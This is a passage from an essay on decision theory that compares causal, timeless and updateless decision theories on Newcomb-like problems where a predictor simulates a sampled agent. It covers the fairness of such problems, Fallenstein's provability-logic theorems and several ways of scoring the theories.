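If the CDT agents all take Box 1, the money goes to Box 2. A CDT player who realises this will want Box 2. But the simulated CDT agents reason in the same way, and if they all take Box 2, the money goes to Box 1. It also goes there if they all take any one of Boxes 3 to 10.

Randomising doesn't give CDT agents a stable choice either. Once a CDT player knows the probabilities with which CDT agents choose each box, it can work out which box contains the money, and it will want to take that box every time. If all CDT agents did so, that box would be the most popular and wouldn't contain the money. Spreading their choices evenly also fails, because the tie puts the money in Box 1, and each agent would then prefer that box. If the predictor broke ties randomly, spreading evenly would be stable, since no box would be better than any other.

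This argument doesn't depend on how many CDT agents are in the sample. If the predictor knows the exact probabilities, a one-in-a-million share of CDT agents is enough to change where it puts the money. If it ignores differences that small, CDT players can safely take Box 1.

TDT agents might not keep choosing evenly if they could rely on CDT agents to take a particular box. If 20 percent of the sample always took Box 1, the TDT agents could avoid that box and choose evenly among the other nine. The money would be in Box 2, and each TDT agent would have a one-in-nine chance of winning, slightly better than before.

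### What does a CDT agent do without a stable choice?

A commenter had already noticed that CDT doesn't seem to have a well-defined decision when the predictor simulates only CDT agents. drnickbone suggested that a simulated CDT agent might try to simulate itself and loop forever. If the predictor could prove this, it would give every box a probability of zero and put the money in Box 1 because the boxes were tied. But a real CDT agent might work that out and take Box 1, and then the simulated agent should be able to do the same.

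Another commenter thought that a CDT program that reasons by proof would fail to prove anything useful and fall back on a default set by its programmer. The program would still make a choice, but the default would determine it, when CDT was supposed to.

Philosophers call this problem decision instability. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting for him. Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer. Solomon writes in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that it is an open problem how causal theorists should respond to pure cases of this kind. Neal finds that CDT can also be unstable in a variant called Newcomb insurance, but argues that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision there.

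Solomon considers dynamic deliberation, in which an agent adjusts its inclinations as it thinks. In *Death in Damascus*, the man can settle when he is equally inclined towards both cities, because neither then looks safer. The ten-box game has no point where the agent can settle. An agent that keeps shifting a little towards whichever box currently has the money will stay near an even spread, but the tie rule pushes it away whenever it gets there.

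*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn from rewards when the environment can respond to their policies. It proves that a ratifiable policy always exists in its setting, although some learners can't converge to one. The ten-box game with CDT agents in the sample has no ratifiable policy for those agents, so it must fall outside that setting. The methods for adjusting a CDT agent's self-locating beliefs don't guarantee a solution either, because a small change in the agents' probabilities can move the money to a different box.

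### A game against any theory

Another commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out that Problem 2 doesn't depend on how TDT works. For any theory X, the predictor can put the prize in the box that X agents are least likely to choose, with the same tie rule. An X player then can't win more than 10 percent of the time. An agent that follows another theory, Y, and has enough computing power can simulate an X agent, find out where the prize is and take it. So for every theory there is a game in which some other theory does better. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a formal version of this argument.

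The winner needn't be a good theory, or even reason at all. If the prize is in Box 1, a program that always takes Box 1 will win, however badly it does on other problems.

Suppose somebody patches X with a rule to take Box 1 in this game. The patched agents will beat the original X agents whenever the predictor simulates the original theory. But the predictor can simulate the patched theory instead, and then the money is in Box 2. A commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in which adding an unprovable statement as an axiom to a system of arithmetic produces a new system with an unprovable statement of its own. Others doubted that the analogy was exact, since a problem can refer to itself without having the structure of a Gödel sentence.

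The argument assumes that the predictor can work out what X agents will do. The same commenter noted an exception for an agent with a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. A predictor without one couldn't simulate that agent, so it couldn't set up the game against it.

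## Which of these games is a fair test, and how to score the theories

If every theory loses some game, we learn little from a loss until we know whether the game was a fair test. The table below lists the main games with their usual payoffs. CDT agents are certain that they are the player in every row except the one marked otherwise, where they are uncertain and want the player to do well.

| The predictor simulates | Does this depend on the player? | TDT player | CDT player |
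|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own code | Yes | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| Always TDT | No | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |
| TDT or CDT, by a fair coin | No | One box, $500,000 | Both boxes, $501,000 |
| The same, with CDT agents unsure who they are | No | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| CDT 10% of the time, otherwise one of 10,000 TDT variants, all linked | No | One box, $900,000 | Both boxes, $901,000 |
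| The same, with only exact copies linked | No | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| One of two programs, with the player told of any match | No | One box after a match, $500,500 | Both boxes, $501,000 |
| Always TDT, with ten boxes | No | A random box, $100,000 | Box 1, $1,000,000 |

TDT earns more only in the first row, which is also the only row where the program the predictor simulates depends on the player. The dispute about fairness is therefore mostly about whether a game can be fair when that program is chosen without regard to who is playing.

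### What counts as fair?

Yudkowsky's test requires a problem to be decision-determined. This means that its mechanism, the procedure that turns an agent into a payoff, may use only the agent's choices in decisions the agent really faces. Newcomb's problem uses the player's choice twice, when the predictor fills Box B and when the player picks.

In a stricter class, the action-determined problems, the mechanism can use only choices the agent has already made. Newcomb's problem isn't in this class, because the predictor acts before the player does. Yudkowsky says that on these action-determined problems, no agent can beat a CDT agent, and TDT gives the same answers as CDT.

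Read literally, Problem 1 belongs to both classes. The contents of Box B depend on a program that is the same for every player, and the only fact about the player that the rules use is which boxes it takes. The same is true of any sampling distribution that doesn't depend on the player. So TDT should agree with CDT in Problem 1, but the two theories disagree.

Yudkowsky also describes an imaginary agent called Gloria, who knows the average payoff for each choice in a decision-determined problem and picks the choice with the highest. Nobody can do better than Gloria in such a problem, and a TDT agent was meant to match her whenever it fully knew the mechanism. In Problem 1, the average payoff is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so Gloria takes both.

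A TDT player would write a different list, with only $1,000 for taking both boxes. Gloria's method works only if one list holds for every agent, but TDT gives one list for TDT players and another for everybody else. By Yudkowsky's definition, Problem 1 is therefore fair if we go by the code and unfair if we go by what TDT implies would have happened. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* said that the game passes Yudkowsky's test, yet "acts like an unfair test".

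We can't tell from the record of past games which list is right. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. But some people have a gene that would make them ill for only a day after vaccine B, and by coincidence none of them has taken it. The record makes it look as though only the choice of vaccine matters, when the gene matters too. Similarly, in Problem 1, the record shows $1,000,000 for every one-boxer and $1,001,000 for every two-boxer, but no TDT player has ever taken both boxes.

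A later definition doesn't resolve this. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, "not directly on their algorithm". Including policies admits problems like *Counterfactual Mugging*, where the predictor rewards a player after heads for what it would have done after tails. The older definition excludes that problem because a player whose coin lands heads never faces the request for $100. A fixed sampling distribution satisfies both definitions, so any disadvantage TDT players have because of their algorithm is indirect.

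In their work on functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares informally defined a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They saw a difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game and a CDT agent might win, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

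They suggested comparing FDT's result in this game with CDT's result in a matching game, where the copy runs CDT. They didn't know how to find the matching game in general, but for drnickbone's games we only need to swap the two names. In Problem 1, a TDT player gets $1,000,000 when the predictor simulates TDT, and a CDT player gets $1,000 when the predictor simulates CDT. This is the same comparison as in Newcomb's problem, and TDT wins it by $999,000.

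In the coin game, swapping the two theories' names changes nothing, so CDT keeps its $1,000 lead. If a fair problem is one that treats the two names alike, the coin game is completely fair.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask whether a theory picks out the best action available to the agent, rather than dividing problems into fair and unfair ones. The same dispute then arises over what "available" means. Like Yudkowsky, they imagine every run of the agent's algorithm choosing differently. By that standard, $1,001,000 was never available to a TDT player in Problem 1, though by the causal standard it was, because the money was in the room.

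### Does the player know that it is the player?

One commenter on drnickbone's post thought Problem 1 was unfair for another reason. Any agent that doesn't use TDT can work out that it isn't the simulated agent. TDT agents lack this information because they use TDT, and no choice they make could give it to them. Another commenter agreed, and said that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't cover this kind of unfairness.

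A different game from the same thread shows how much such information can help a player. The predictor tosses a coin and offers a prize for guessing how it landed. It shows the player TDT's source code if the coin landed heads, and the player's own source code if it landed tails. A CDT player can tell the two apart and always wins, while a TDT player sees the same code either way and wins half the time. The payoff depends only on the guess and the coin, so the game meets the definitions above, but it obviously doesn't test anyone's decision theory.

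We can measure the value of the information in Problem 1 by giving it to the TDT player. Suppose the predictor tells the real player "you are the player" but told the simulated agent nothing of the kind. This breaks the link between their choices, as a day's warning of the game would, so the TDT player can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. CDT's whole lead in Problem 1 is therefore the value of knowing that one is the player.

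This seems the best reason not to count Problem 1 against TDT, because it doesn't also excuse CDT's result in Newcomb's problem. There, the predictor simulates whoever is playing, so no player can use its own decision theory to rule out being the simulated agent.

TDT's result in the coin game is harder to excuse. The predictor might have simulated either kind of agent, so neither kind has information that the other lacks. CDT agents do better because they are all certain that they are the player, and the simulated ones are wrong.

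Yudkowsky and Soares required accurate beliefs, and a defender of TDT could use this to rule out the coin game as long as CDT agents are certain that they are the real player. A causal theorist can answer that the real player's belief is true, and only the real player gets paid. The causal theorist can also answer that CDT agents who care only about their own money keep their $1,000 lead without being mistaken about who they are.

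Equal information is also a demanding condition. If a biased coin makes the predictor simulate TDT 90 percent of the time, a TDT agent has more reason than a CDT agent to suspect that it is simulated. A strict version of the rule would exclude every game with uneven odds. Some people dislike this whole approach, and one critic asked why anybody should define fair problems in a way that leaves out a hard problem that a better theory might solve.

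### "Why aren't you rich?" in reverse

In Problem 1, a CDT player can ask a TDT player why it isn't rich. The TDT player would naturally reply, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that its rival got a better deal, since of the two, only the CDT player could have two full boxes.

drnickbone noticed the resemblance, and pointed out that the predictor in Problem 1 might seem to be "rewarding irrationality", the very charge that causal theorists make about Newcomb's problem. The resemblance is closer than that. Here is the most that each player could have got in each game, first if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, as a causal theorist does, and then if we let them vary with every linked choice, as TDT does:

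| | CDT player, boxes fixed | TDT player, boxes fixed | CDT player, boxes vary | TDT player, boxes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Problem 1 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

If we hold the boxes fixed, the two players had unequal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and equal ones in Problem 1, and the reverse is true if we let the boxes vary. So by each theory's own account of what was possible, its followers had a worse deal than their rivals in the game they lost and an equal deal in the game they won.

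A TDT player can make the same argument that Joyce wrote for Rachel, the two-boxer who wishes she had Irene's options but doesn't endorse Irene's choice. The TDT player can wish it had a CDT player's options in Problem 1 and still think that leaving Box A behind was right for a player in its own position.

A one-boxer can accept this defence for TDT and reject it for CDT if choices are linked in the way TDT assumes. Yudkowsky's answer to Rachel was that she could have had Irene's options by one-boxing, since the predictor rewards anyone who does. A TDT player in Problem 1 can say that no choice would have given it the CDT player's options, because the simulated agent would have made the same choice. A causal theorist denies that choices are linked this way, and will say that the TDT player only had to take the other box as well.

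The size of the losses doesn't decide the matter either. CDT loses Newcomb's problem by *b* − *a*, and TDT loses Problem 1 by *a*. With the usual sums, CDT loses by $999,000 and TDT by $1,000. With $500,000 in Box A the two losses are equal, and with $999,999 CDT loses by one dollar. A one-boxer who relies on the riches argument alone should be as troubled by Problem 1 as a two-boxer is by Newcomb's problem. The one-boxer needs a reason for letting the contents of the boxes vary with the choice, and comparing earnings doesn't provide one.

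### Two theorems

In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem of provability logic. Provability logic is ordinary logic with an extra symbol that means "it is provable in arithmetic that", where arithmetic means the standard axioms for whole numbers. An agent has a finite list of actions, and a problem has a finite list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst. The formulas for a theory may mention the problem only in statements about what is provable, so an agent can reason about the problem but can't run it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every theory takes a definite action in every problem and gets a definite outcome.

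Let *A* and *B* be the actions of two agents, and let *P* be the rule that gives the outcome. Fallenstein calls a problem *extensional*, as a formal version of "fair", if arithmetic can prove that

(*A* ↔ *B*) → (*P*(*A*) ↔ *P*(*B*)).

A game is fair if two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the player's program. It isn't fair if the predictor fills Box B only when it can prove in arithmetic that the player will one-box. Suppose that one player always one-boxes, while another one-boxes if arithmetic is consistent and two-boxes if it isn't. Both one-box, because arithmetic is consistent. But the predictor can't prove that consistency within arithmetic, so it leaves Box B empty for the second player.

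The theorem says that for any theory *T* in this setting, with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is an extensional problem in which *T* gets only the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best. The proof constructs the problem:

1. Work out what *T* does in this very problem. The fixed-point theorem ensures that this makes sense.
2. Give the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same as *T*.
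3. Give the best outcome to any agent that does something else.

An agent that always takes some action other than *T*'s gets the best outcome, but *T* can't act differently from itself, so it gets the second-best. The problem is extensional because *T*'s action is a fact about *T* and is the same whoever is playing. drnickbone's ten-box game extends the idea to agents that randomise.

Fallenstein's other result is more encouraging. It concerns a version of updateless decision theory that chooses by searching for proofs:

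```
for outcome in outcomes:          # best outcome first
    for action in actions:
        if provable(action, "leads to", outcome):
            return action
return actions[0]                 # if nothing is provable
```

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement we can add to the axioms of arithmetic so that this agent gets the best outcome any agent could get. Fallenstein had earlier proved a similar result with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares for agents that search only for proofs below a certain length.

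The proof starts from the fact that an extensional problem has a fixed list of actions and their outcomes, even if the list is hard to work out. If we add this list to the agent's axioms, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, and it is certain to find such a proof if it hasn't stopped sooner. Whenever it stops, it takes the action its proof was about and gets the proven outcome, because all the axioms are true.

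Anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent that proved it won't take some action could also prove that the action leads to any outcome. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this doesn't happen because an agent that found such a proof would take the action, and a false statement would then be provable in arithmetic.

The two theorems don't contradict each other. Each theory is defeated by some problem, even though any given problem has a version of UDT that does as well as possible on it. That version has an extra axiom, so it isn't the version that the problem simulates. In Problem 1, if the predictor simulates plain UDT, the extra axiom would be Gloria's list, and a player with that axiom would take both boxes. If the predictor then simulated the improved version, the list would change and the player would need a new axiom.

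A commenter suggested a stronger result, which Fallenstein also proved. UDT does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms let it prove what the rival would choose and what the rival would get. The commenter thought a CDT agent's win over UDT is therefore weak evidence of which theory is wiser. The CDT agent wins by thinking for longer than the UDT agent can, and a UDT agent could do equally well if it were told the CDT agent's choice. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found that a strong enough assumption about the consistency of arithmetic can replace the special axiom for each problem.

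That defence works when the agent is missing a fact that it could safely learn. It is weaker for the simulated program, which would have a reason to do something else if it learned what it was going to do. The theorems also don't cover random draws like the one in the coin game, and no computer could run the agent in general, because the agent has to know when a proof doesn't exist. But the theorems do show that no theory in this setting can be best in every problem where payoffs depend only on actions. If that condition is all fairness requires, we can't reject TDT merely because it loses a fair game.

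### Three ways to keep score

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. According to Schwarz, the intuition behind functional decision theory is that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. But in Problem 1, taking both boxes is good for any single player and bad for everyone if the simulated agent does it too. So we need to decide whose behaviour we imagine changing.

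The simplest way to score the theories is to compare one player's earnings under each theory while keeping the rules fixed. In Newcomb's problem, changing the player's theory also changes the simulated program, because the predictor simulates the player. When the simulated agent is drawn from a fixed distribution, changing the player's theory changes only the player's own choice, so CDT earns more than TDT by the contents of Box A whenever TDT one-boxes. This is the right score for someone deciding which program to send.

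Which theory scores better depends heavily on which games we expect to play. drnickbone asked whether predictors are more likely to set problems like Newcomb's, where TDT does well, than problems like these. If a fraction *q* of the games are Newcomb's problem and the rest are Problem 1, TDT's average lead is *qb* − *a*. With the usual sums, TDT breaks even when one game in a thousand is Newcomb's problem, so it can lead even if predictors set Newcomb's problem far less often than Problem 1.

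A player can also earn less than another without having chosen badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1 because any higher number would earn it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets $1 and the worse one gets $9.

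That suggests scoring a player against the best it could have done. One commenter on drnickbone's post imagined a version of Newcomb's problem in which CDT agents also get $1 billion for turning up. A TDT agent can't match that, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. Under this scoring, the billion doesn't count in CDT's favour.

The trouble is that the two theories disagree about what a player could have done. Here is how far each player falls short of its best possible result on each view:

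| | CDT player, boxes fixed | TDT player, boxes fixed | CDT player, boxes vary | TDT player, boxes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $0 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $0 |
| Problem 1 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Coin game | $0 | $1,000 | $499,000 | $0 |

A theory judged by its own view always gets a perfect score, because the score measures exactly what the theory maximises. This is useful for checking whether an agent has applied its theory correctly, but it can't help us choose between theories.

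The third score is the average payoff if everyone followed the same theory. Sjölander uses this score in his condition for CDT to beat EDT, which is Δ < *a*/*b*. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could spread a theory through a whole population, perhaps by education. The predictor may notice the change of theory from things like eye movements or brain activity, and Δ measures how much this raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction.

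Sjölander compares CDT with EDT and with a theory of his own, but not with TDT, and he doesn't discuss simulated programs. To extend the measure to drnickbone's games, we have to decide whether simulated agents belong to the population. Δ then becomes the increase in the chance that the simulated agent two-boxes when the population switches from TDT to CDT. If only the players switch, Δ is zero under a fixed sampling distribution. If the simulated agents switch too, Δ is one:

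| CDT's lead if we change | Newcomb's problem | Problem 1 | Coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the player's theory | −$999,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Everyone's theory | −$999,000 | −$999,000 | −$999,000 |

When everyone runs the same theory, the sampling distribution no longer matters, and all the two-box games turn into Newcomb's problem. If everyone runs TDT, the predictor can only draw a TDT agent, so Box B is full and every player gets $1,000,000. If everyone runs CDT and is sure of being the player, every player gets $1,000.

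Soares and Fallenstein make the same distinction for two copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If we can change one copy's code after the copying, we should make it defect, because the other copy won't change. If we are writing the code that somebody will later copy, we should make it cooperate.

In an intermediate case, a policy might reach every player and one in a hundred of the programs that the predictor could draw, so Δ is 0.01. Spreading TDT instead of CDT then makes a full Box B one percentage point more likely, which is worth $10,000 to each player, but costs each player the $1,000 in Box A. The net advantage of TDT is $9,000 per player.

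A TDT player one-boxes when the linked share *L* is above *a*/*b*, but the policy-maker gains from one-boxing only when Δ is above *a*/*b*. TDT therefore does worse exactly when *L* is above *a*/*b* and Δ is below it. For this to happen, the predictor must be likely enough to simulate a linked program that TDT leaves Box A behind, but changing the players' theory must not affect those programs.

However, changing everyone's theory at once is a generous test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Alice and Bob's payoffs, agents in a population that always cooperates score $3 each, the same as in a population of TDT agents. But a single unconditional cooperator among defectors gets nothing, while a TDT agent that recognises them as defectors gets $1. A policy-maker can also use the score to decide which theory to teach, but it is of little use to a player who can't choose anyone else's theory. A player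 who has learned the recommended theory will still earn $1,000 less than a CDT player who plays after the same simulation.
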